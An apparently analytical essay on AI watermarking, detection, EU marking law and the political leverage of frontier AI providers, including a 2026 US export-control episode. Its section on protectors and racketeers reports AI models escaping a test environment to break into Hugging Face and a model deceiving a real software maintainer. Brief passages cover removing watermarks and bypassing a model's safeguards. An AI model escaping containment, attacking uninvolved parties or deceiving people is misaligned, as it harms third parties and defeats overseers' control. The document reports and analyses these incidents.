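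Other companies now use the same system. OpenAI began adding SynthID marks to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it offers a public tool that checks whether content came from OpenAI. Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia are also partners, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

An attacker can use a public detector to test edits until the mark disappears. Google can limit how often each person checks, but it cannot keep the detector both fully open and fully secret. An attacker who runs an open-weight generator may not need to remove a mark at all, because the encoder works after the picture is complete and can be left out. OpenAI's tool therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds no mark.

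### Detectors for unmarked content

Detectors that look for signs of AI in the content itself do not need the cooperation of the company that made the generator. *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, early 2026) found that such detectors recognised real images better than fake ones. Most missed AI edits to real photographs. The White House posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most detectors judged it to be real.

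Detectors have particular trouble with images from unfamiliar generators. Notebookcheck tested six detectors on a picture from Nano Banana Pro, then a new Google generator, after removing the picture's metadata. Two of the six failed in the easiest round, even though Google's visible logo was still on the picture. A reliable error rate would require far more than one picture, but Notebookcheck plausibly suggests that the detectors failed because they had been trained on older generators and not yet on this one's patterns.

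Some detectors of AI-written text do better, and at least one commercial product has made few errors on text from several frontier models. But the makers of these detectors can update them without notice, so Epoch AI had to record which versions it used when it tested text detectors in June 2026.

If fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with the alerts from the hospital's logs. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 pictures and 1% of them are fake. Its detector flags 95% of the fakes and 5% of the real pictures. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 real pictures. The share of flagged pictures that are fake is

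95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five in six of the pictures flagged as fake would be real. If the newspaper checked only pictures that already looked suspicious, and half of those were fake, 95% of the pictures the same detector flagged would be fake. The figure would be about 91% if only 1% of pictures were fake but the detector flagged just 0.1% of the real ones.

More compute might help detector developers reduce false alarms, but they also need examples from the newest generators. A generator's owner has those examples first, so a frontier firm could build the best early detector for its own model. That advantage fades once the public can use the generator and rival detector makers can collect samples.

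### The marking duties in European law

Governments have started to require AI companies to identify the content their systems generate. Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, companies that offer generative AI in the European Union must add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text it produces. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies four more months for systems already on the market, and that period ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

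Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use these systems professionally to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. There are exceptions, for instance where an editor takes responsibility for the text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with European law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to give the public a way to detect their content. IPTC (2026) notes that only C2PA currently meets the code's description of signed metadata. European law may therefore strengthen C2PA, the coalition that keeps the trust list, even though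 the code does not name it.

The code also makes it a little harder to cut off European users. According to Freshfields, a detector must run on servers in the EU or on the user's own equipment, and must normally be free. Using servers in the EU gives limited protection, because an American firm can still switch off the ones it controls. A copy that users run themselves would keep working, though it might not recognise newer marks.

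Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to set up a shared way of finding the right detector, so that fact-checkers don't have to try each company's detector in turn. Detectors for unmarked content remain optional because the code treats them as not yet mature, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

California introduced a similar requirement on 2 August for AI providers with at least a million users, and early compliance was poor. That month Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. Companies may have improved since then, as the deadline for older systems had not yet passed. Even full compliance would not cover people who download a generator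 and remove the step that marks its output.

### Proving that a user is a person

A signed photograph does not show whether the account that posted it belongs to a person or is one of 10,000 accounts run by an AI model. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials to deal with this. A trusted institution would check that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential, then issue one to their phone. They could then use the phone to prove to a website that they hold a valid credential, without revealing their name.

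The proposal also limits how many accounts one person can open. Each website would see a different pseudonym for the same person, so it could recognise someone who tried to register twice, but two websites could not match their records of that person. With five accepted issuers, one person could hold up to five credentials and open up to five accounts on each website, still far fewer than an AI model can open today with invented names.

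The cryptography runs on an ordinary phone, but checking the people who apply for credentials is hard. Governments are natural issuers because they already keep birth records and issue passports. Banks or universities could issue credentials to people they know. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead scans people's irises to stop anyone from registering twice. Authorities in Kenya and Spain temporarily halted its scanning over concerns about personal data.

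A credential cannot show that its owner is the one using it, because the owner could sell it or let an AI agent use it. Issuers can revoke credentials they know someone has sold, but they could also revoke those of honest users. If most websites required a government credential, a government could keep a critic off most of the internet by refusing to renew theirs.

### Privacy and exclusion

Signed photographs can also endanger the people who take them. A record of where and when someone photographed a police beating could help the police find the photographer. The standard-setters reply that provenance does not require a name. Creators who want to attach their identity use a separate specification, which IPTC's *C2PA FAQs* describes as supporting privacy. The European code tells companies to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the basic AI mark. This answers most of the objection,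 but a certificate used by only one camera could still link all of that camera's pictures.

Small developers may also struggle to join. DigiCert (2026) points out that anyone can download free software that signs pictures, but only approved products can get a certificate that C2PA's list supports. DigiCert sells certificates, so it benefits when companies believe free software is not enough, but its description matches C2PA's rules. C2PA calls its approval process transparent and unbiased. It approves products rather than photographers, so a freelancer with an approved camera can sign pictures without asking anyone's permission.

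That does not help someone with an old phone, or the volunteer who maintains a free editing program and has no time for a security review. The price of a certificate need not exclude them, since the non-profit Let's Encrypt already gives websites similar ones for free. The harm would grow if newspapers and courts began to distrust unsigned pictures. They have little reason to do so while hardly any real photographs on the web are signed.

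### Platforms, device makers and issuers

Control over authentication lies mostly with the companies that make cameras and phones, the bodies that issue or recognise certificates, and the platforms that decide what users see. Leica can sign a photograph and Instagram can hide the signature, both without a frontier AI model. A dependent state could set up its own certificate authority for a small fraction of the cost of training an AI model, but getting foreign phones and social networks to recognise that authority would be much harder.

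Watermarks are the main exception. The firm that owns a generator decides whether to mark its output and who can read the mark, and the largest generators belong to frontier AI firms. But the firm's power comes from owning the generator and the decoder. A competitor with twice the compute could not read the marks without access to the decoder.

One company can also hold several of these positions. Google develops frontier models, makes phones that sign photographs, owns YouTube, belongs to C2PA and supplies the watermark that OpenAI and others have adopted. The shared system due in February 2027 should show a fact-checker which company's detector to use for a picture, but if the watermark is Google's, the fact-checker will still need Google's decoder to read it.

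## When does dependence on a protector become political leverage?

A company that provides a service has leverage over a client only if it can obtain a concession by threatening to withhold the service or promising to supply it. Google could stop checking for its watermark on behalf of a newspaper it disliked, and Anthropic can close a hospital's account, but neither company gains anything from that alone. The client can always refuse the concession and go without the service. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in trade and military alliances.

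### Need and alternatives

The simplest account comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He argues that this power equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants something that A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, not to a person or company. The same AI firm may have a lot of power over a water utility with no technical staff, and almost none over a bank that has its own security team and contracts with several developers.

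The firm also depends on its clients for money, so its advantage is the difference between the two dependences. According to Emerson, a client can narrow the gap in four ways:

- **Want the service less.** A hospital can disconnect its scanners from the internet, so that it has less to defend.
- **Find another source.** It can install an open-weight model.
- **Make the supplier want the relationship more.** A state can offer a prestigious contract or a site for a data centre.
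- **Join with other clients.** Fifty hospitals that buy together are harder to lose than one.

Clients can also get used to the supplier's demands. A ministry might rewrite its AI policy to suit its supplier and come to believe in the new policy. It would then resent the pressure less but be just as exposed to the next demand.

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to trade between states. A country that can interrupt trade has influence over a partner that would struggle to replace the lost goods or customers. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe, which had begun for economic reasons because Germany and its partners were all short of sound currency. Hirschman concluded that even harmless trade can give one country power over another, whether or not anyone planned it.

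He also described how states protect themselves through trade by building up stocks and buying from reliable partners. An article on interest.co.nz compares this with today's stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make more semiconductors at home. A downloaded AI model is unusually easy to stockpile, although it becomes outdated much faster than stockpiled metal.

### What the price leaves over

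Suppose that a frontier model's protection is worth 100 to a hospital and that its best alternative, a free open-weight model, is worth 70. The units could be thousands of dollars a month. If both were free, the hospital would give up anything worth less than 30 to keep the frontier service. If the frontier service costs 25, only 5 is left:

largest concession = (100 − 70) − 25 = 5

A demand that would cost the hospital more than 5 would make it switch. The table shows how this limit changes.

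| Situation | Value of frontier service | Value of best alternative | Extra price of frontier service | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier service is free | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Frontier service costs 25 | 100 | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Another firm offers an equal service at the same price | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat comes in the middle of an attack | 100 | 20 | 25 | 55 |

The last row assumes that the hospital would need a week to get the open-weight model working. That delay would hardly matter in a normal month, but it would be serious while staff were trying to remove an intruder. A supplier can therefore have much more leverage for a few days than the quality of the alternatives suggests. The hospital can avoid most of this danger by installing the alternative beforehand and practising with it.

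*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) challenges Hirschman's theory by using bargaining theory to show that lopsided dependence does not by itself give the less dependent side political influence. A supplier in a strong position can use its advantage to raise its price, but once it has done so, it can get a political concession only by giving something back.

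Suppose the firm has raised its price to 30, which leaves the hospital indifferent between the two models. The firm now wants the hospital to lobby against a new AI law, and the hospital would pay up to 8 to avoid this. The hospital will agree only if the firm cuts the price by at least 8, and the firm will offer that only if the lobbying is worth more than 8 to it. The frontier model's 30-point advantage no longer affects the deal, which depends on whether the firm values the lobbying more than the hospital minds doing it.

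Wagner also concludes that a large state which sets its tariffs to extract the most from its trade has no political influence left over. He suspects that adding more countries to the model would, if anything, weaken the effect of lopsided dependence. But he accepts that an interruption of supply can give a foreign supplier more bargaining power than market prices imply, especially when the scarce good is not rationed by price. Trusted-access programmes ration access by vetting users.

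Frontier firms also often charge clients much less than the service is worth to them. They mostly sell at list prices, so a client who values the service at 130 pays the same as one who values it at 100. They also give some services away, as Anthropic did with its credits for Project Glasswing and OpenAI is doing for essential services. These subsidies help a hospital that receives them, but they also increase what it would lose if the firm withdrew them. When a government demands a political concession, it may find that clients still have a surplus to lose, because the firm set its price without such a concession in mind.

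### What a threat costs the supplier

Cutting off a client also costs the supplier something. In a bargaining model of trade crises, *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) sets the concession at half the difference between the two sides' losses:

concession = ½ × (client's loss − supplier's loss)

If the firm charges the hospital 25 and spends 20 on serving it, each would lose 5 if the firm cut the hospital off, so the concession is zero. This agrees with Wagner's argument, since two sides who split the gains from a sale equally would lose the same amount by ending it. The firm has more leverage if it charges less for the same service. At a price of 21, the hospital would lose 9 and the firm 1, so the firm could obtain a concession worth 4.

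The same model includes a norm against giving in to coercion, which lets supplies fall somewhat before shortages put pressure on a government. If voters would accept a loss of 3 out of the 9 before complaining, the concession falls from 4 to 2.5. Public anger at a foreign supplier could therefore help a dependent state hold out, at least for a while.

Large suppliers often lose little when trade stops. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models a halt in trade between the two countries in each of the 3,160 possible pairs among 80 economies. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth if trade with the United States stopped, while the United States would lose about 1 per cent or less in either case. Most of this difference comes from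 size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil call this difference power. It measures how badly one country can hurt another in the short run, before prices adjust. That is not enough to establish leverage, because the figures don't show what Canada would concede to avoid the loss, or whether the United States would accept even a 1 per cent loss to win that concession.

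Losing one hospital as a client is trivial for an AI firm, but the reaction of its other clients may not be. Suppose the firm has 1,000 other clients, each bringing in a profit of 5, and one in a hundred leaves after seeing it cut off the hospital. The firm loses another 50, so it gives up 55 in total to inflict a loss of 5 on the hospital. It would probably threaten to withdraw protection only if it could do so quietly, or if other clients thought the hospital was a special case.

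A government that orders the cut-off bears little of this commercial loss, which makes its threat more believable. The American order of June 2026 has also made such a threat much easier to imagine. But for the threat to work, the client must also believe the promise that giving in will end the demands. If the hospital expects another demand next month, it gains little by giving in to this one and would do better to spend the money on leaving.

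### Hubs that can watch and cut off

Some services are hard to leave because everyone else uses them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. One example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that wants to leave has to persuade the banks it deals with to leave too.

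A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, the state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as jurisdiction. The United States and its European allies could together do both with SWIFT. For internet traffic, the United States had institutions that could make companies hand over information, but none that could make them exclude another country.

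The comparison with frontier AI is only partly right. A hospital gains almost nothing from using the same model as the clinic down the road, so it can switch on its own. Only a few firms make the strongest models because these models are expensive to build, so the market is concentrated, but it is not a network. Threat detection is more like a network, because a security company that watches thousands of clients can warn each of them about attacks on the others. C2PA's trust list is even more like one, because a signature is useful only if readers' devices recognise it.

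For AI services, the panopticon effect may matter more than the chokepoint effect. A government could demand a supplier's records of a hospital's weaknesses without threatening the hospital, which might never find out. But a cut-off would be visible and would give every other client a reason to look for alternatives.

Clients who escape dependence on one hub sometimes create another. In the 1970s, European banks and American competitors of First National City Bank of New York built SWIFT together because they worried about depending on that bank's messaging system, MARTI. SWIFT's success eventually gave governments a much larger hub to use as leverage, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. A shared AI defence service for dependent states would need rules about who may switch it off, or governments could use it against its members in the same way.

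### Protectors and racketeers

So far the danger has come from someone other than the protector. In 1985 the sociologist Charles Tilly compared the making of European states to organised crime, and defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for reducing it. A legitimate protector, by his definition, shields people from a danger it has little control over, and preferably charges no more than its competitors. Tilly thought that many governments were racketeers, because they protected their citizens from threats that were imaginary or that their own actions had caused. On his account, a protector can be a racketeer without intending the harm.

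Two tests in July 2026 show why the comparison with AI firms is tempting. In the first, OpenAI reduced the safeguards on some of its models to measure how well they could attack software. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part.

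AISI, the British institute, ran the other test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

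OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack resembles Tilly's definition in one respect, because the company recommended its models as a remedy for the kind of attack they had just carried out. The statement in which OpenAI admitted responsibility also encouraged other defenders to apply for its trusted-access programme. OpenAI gave access to Hugging Face too, which had needed such help a few days earlier, when the safeguards on frontier models blocked its investigation. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

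OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face differed from a protection racket, in which the racketeer can spare the people who pay. OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target, asked it for nothing, and could not have sold it immunity from other attackers. Hugging Face had also begun to contain the attack with open-weight models before the two companies' staff were in contact. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the incident to people who turned off safeguards and failed to isolate the test. This makes OpenAI look less like an extortionist than like a chemical plant that leaks and also sells gas masks, and we should want inspectors and liability for such a plant.

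The analogy fits the AISI test even less well, because a public body ran it and Anthropic had no opportunity to charge the maintainer for protection. Both incidents show that a test can endanger people who never agreed to take part, and that a testing body needs strong containment as much as a company does.

Tilly's definition of racketeering fits the industry better than it fits any one firm. Frontier developers keep making models that are better at attacking, open-weight developers catch up several months later, and defenders then want the next frontier model, so the firms' own work helps create demand for their protection. But no single firm could end the danger by stopping, because its competitors in the United States and China would probably continue. A firm would come much closer to racketeering if it released attack tools while selling the defence, or hid the flaws it found from everyone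 except its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported many flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs, whose fixes protect people who pay the firms nothing.

The threat could also be imaginary. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some companies' warnings about their own models are part of a sales technique known as "fear, uncertainty and doubt", at a time when developers need enormous investment. That is a fair reason to discount what the firms say about themselves, but not AISI's results or the NCSC's reports of real attacks, since neither agency sells a model.

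### Three cases of American protection

The United States has supplied other states with troops, intelligence and satellite navigation, all of which were hard to replace at the time. The table shows what the United States asked for in each case and what happened.

| Case | Demand | Concession | Long-run response |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1961–76 | cover the dollar cost of American troops and help protect American gold | arms purchases, then loans and a pledge not to exchange dollars for gold | kept American protection and negotiated an end to the payments |
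| Ukraine, March 2025 | move towards a ceasefire | accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire | turned more to European intelligence |
| Satellite navigation, 2001–04 | keep Europe's planned system clear of American military signals | the European Union changed its signal design | Europe and China completed their own systems |

#### West Germany's gold pledge

In the early 1960s, the United States kept about a quarter of a million soldiers in West Germany. Their spending sent dollars abroad, which foreign central banks could exchange for American gold at $35 an ounce. Washington was losing gold and wanted the money back. From 1961, West Germany agreed to offset the cost by buying American weapons.

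By 1966 a budget crisis had left West Germany unable to keep up its purchases, and Chancellor Ludwig Erhard asked President Lyndon Johnson for relief. Johnson insisted on the payments. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had linked them to the number of American troops, and a group of senators led by Mike Mansfield was already calling for large withdrawals. The senators' pressure made the threat of withdrawal believable, because Johnson could say that Congress might bring the soldiers home even if he objected. Erhard's coalition broke up within weeks in a budget dispute that the payments had helped cause.

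The two governments found a cheaper solution in the spring of 1967. Karl Blessing, president of West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, wrote to the chairman of the American Federal Reserve that the Bundesbank would continue not to exchange its dollars for gold. The Bundesbank also agreed to buy $500 million of American government securities. The United States withdrew up to 35,000 troops and left most of the rest in place.

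Wagner's theory explains this deal well. The pledge was very valuable to Washington but cost West Germany little at the time, because dollars earned interest and gold did not. Its main cost was the risk that the dollar would lose value, as it did after President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971. Blessing said that year that he regretted not being tougher with the Americans.

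France, by contrast, exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold and left NATO's military command in 1966. It had its own nuclear weapons and did not border the Soviet bloc, whereas West Germany bordered the bloc and had promised not to make nuclear weapons. Both of Emerson's variables, need and alternatives, therefore suggest that the United States had more leverage over West Germany than over France. That leverage was still limited, because the United States wanted troops in Europe for its own reasons. The last offset agreement ended in the mid-1970s, even though West Germany never found another protector of comparable strength.

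#### The pause in intelligence for Ukraine

Ukraine had far less time to bargain. After Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of reporters on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended military aid on 3 March and then stopped sharing intelligence. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to an official programme that provided satellite imagery. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The United States lifted its suspensions of military aid and intelligence sharing the same day.

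Ukraine's position was close to the last row of the hospital table. It was under attack, could not quickly replace American warnings of missile launches, and had not been paying a market price for the intelligence. The American government would lose little in the short run by withholding it. Because the intelligence was worth much more to Ukraine than it paid, the United States could demand large concessions by threatening to cut it off.

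The effect of the intelligence pause alone is harder to judge because Washington stopped sending weapons at almost the same time. Zelensky had also written to Trump on 4 March, before officials confirmed the intelligence pause, to say that Ukraine was ready to negotiate. The ceasefire depended on Russia's agreement too, so accepting the proposal may have been a smaller concession than it first appeared. Even in desperate need, Ukraine did not grant everything Trump wanted. It signed a minerals agreement at the end of April, but the final text left out his demand that past American aid be treated as a debt.

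European governments responded by supplying more intelligence. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France now provided two-thirds of what Ukraine received. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and even if it is right, France may not be able to replace particular American satellites. But the pause gave Ukraine and its neighbours a strong reason to look for replacements, and the same American threat will probably be less effective next time.

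#### GPS and its competitors

Anyone with a receiver can use GPS, the American satellite navigation system, for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, which reminded other governments that it controlled the system. Because users paid nothing, they kept the whole benefit, and by the same calculation as in the hospital example, this should have given Washington a great deal of leverage.

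GPS was hard to use as political leverage. Its satellites broadcast to everyone below them, so the United States cannot switch off one country's receivers the way a firm can close one account. It can jam or degrade the signal across a region, but this also affects airlines, ships and friendly states there. Because the United States would also hurt itself, a threat to do this over an ordinary political dispute was hard to believe, though it was much easier to believe in a war.

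The United States objected to the European Union's plan for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. It could not stop the project, but it did win a change to the signal design. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers with concerns that Galileo's signals would overlap with American military ones. The Europeans approved the project's development three months later. In 2004 they agreed to change the design so that American forces could jam Galileo's public signal in a war zone without jamming their own. In return they got a common civilian signal, which made it easier to build receivers that use both Galileo and GPS.

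China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. Chinese accounts blame a loss of GPS for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996. The United States has never confirmed this, and BeiDou was already under way, so the incident can at most have made the project more urgent. BeiDou became a global system in 2020.

This history fits Hirschman's 1978 revision of his own theory, in which he argued that a dependent country often works harder to escape than the dominant country does to keep it, because the relationship matters more to the weaker side. But escape can take years. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, almost 15 years after the Europeans approved its development, and China took 26 years to complete BeiDou. Open-weight AI models have recently matched closed ones in only about half a year, which gives a frontier firm far less time to exploit any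 one lead.

Other satellite navigation systems reduced dependence on GPS without replacing it. Most new phones can receive signals from several systems at once. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones that had been using it kept working with GPS and the others.

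## What happened when Washington cut off access to the strongest models?

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and soon got Ukraine to agree to a ceasefire proposal. Fifteen months later it cut its allies off from two of the strongest AI models, again with almost no warning, but this time it is much harder to find anything it wanted from them in return.

### Waiting for Mythos

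European institutions were struggling to get access to Anthropic's best model well before the cut-off. Project Glasswing began with American partners, and in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain about this. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that EU institutions openly demanded access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test the model.

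In the spring Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected because of security and compute, according to an unnamed official cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. If compute was short, every foreign ministry that used the model would be competing with American agencies for it. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that compute was not a constraint and that it was discussing new members with the government. The objection did not hold for long, and Anthropic's expansion on 2 June was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

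Around the same time, the EU negotiated access to the new Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 9 June Anthropic also publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards.

### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The firm could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

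Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards.

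| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | organisations Anthropic had vetted | the public |
| 12 to 26 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26 to 30 June | selected American organisations | no customers |
| From 30 June or 1 July | approved American government bodies and Glasswing members | the public |
| From September | ENISA as well | the public |

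The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some defenders who had joined Glasswing early could still use the older Mythos Preview throughout. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two American companies among them, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, while ENISA was cut off. Anthropic's other models also stayed available to everyone.

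Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been testing the withdrawn model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy.

Critics argued that the shutdown hurt defenders, but they did not measure the harm. Patch counts for open-source software give a very rough idea of one part of it. The number of fixes known to Anthropic rose by about 120 in the five and a half months from late May. At that rate, 18 days would account for about 13 fixes, and maintainers could still work on flaws already reported to them during the shutdown. This estimate leaves out the repairs that companies make to their own software and any harm to a hospital that needed help with an intruder during the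 shutdown. But where people are the main limit on patching, going less than three weeks without a tool for finding flaws probably did little lasting damage.

### From chips to a running service

American export controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

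Whoever receives a chip or a copy of a model's weights can keep it. When a hospital in Lyon uses Fable 5, it receives only answers to its questions, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly describes the letter as novel because Commerce applied rules designed for separate transfers to a service that anyone can call at any time.

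The Commerce Department had previously said that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department published opinions to this effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that they were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

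Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that Commerce might claim to control:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** The law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack.
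- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest claim and the hardest to defend, since most answers have nothing to do with hacking.

Rozenshtein found the government's legal basis plausible, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter made the second theory harder to sustain because it restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could instead point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers to copy some of its abilities. The essay casts doubt on this argument because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from them. The order also covered every foreigner, although Commerce had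 relied on a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on whether they were legal. A doubtful legal basis weakens a threat, since a judge might block it. But a lawsuit takes weeks or months, and Anthropic had complied with the letter the evening it arrived.

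### Allied reactions

European leaders objected within days. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. President Macron said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly gave other leaders a similar warning at the G7 summit in Évian, France.

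The EU's main aim was to regain access to the models. At the summit on 17 June, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told leaders and technology executives that safe use of the best models was in the interest of both Europe and the US, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. EU and American officials had also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to Financial Times sources cited in Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026). But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the meeting with the AI companies produced nothing conclusive. Ten days after the first reports of the scheme, the US Commerce Department used the phrase "trusted partners" for its own exemptions, and the organisations that Anthropic announced were American.

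Cybersecurity specialists wrote an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 80 people signed it at first, and more than 100 had signed within a week, from allied countries as well as the United States. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They said the order took the best tools away from defenders and that no real risk justified it.

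The controls had ended by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the meeting, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber issues only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, formerly NATO's cyber policy leader, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they don't agree on. She expected them to talk about access on the sidelines instead, The Next Web reports. Sideline talks suit the United States, because it can deal with each ally separately. In Emerson's terms, the allies were not using the option of joining with other clients.

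### The case for the order

The American government had a serious reason to act. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, which Anthropic had built from the same class of model it had considered too dangerous to release in April. If a simple trick removed the safeguards, criminals and foreign spies would have had a powerful attack tool for the price of a subscription. Unauthorised people had also reportedly gained access to restricted models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* adds that officials suspected Chinese organisations might use American models to attack essential US services.

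The government also says it tried a milder approach before imposing export controls. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the firm had refused. According to Bracy, a senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading.

Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the firm said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. The German Marshall Fund reports that every model Anthropic later tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had the most to lose from the order, so its word alone would not settle the matter, but the specialists who signed the open letter broadly agreed with it. Amazon's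 warning also deserves some weight, because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

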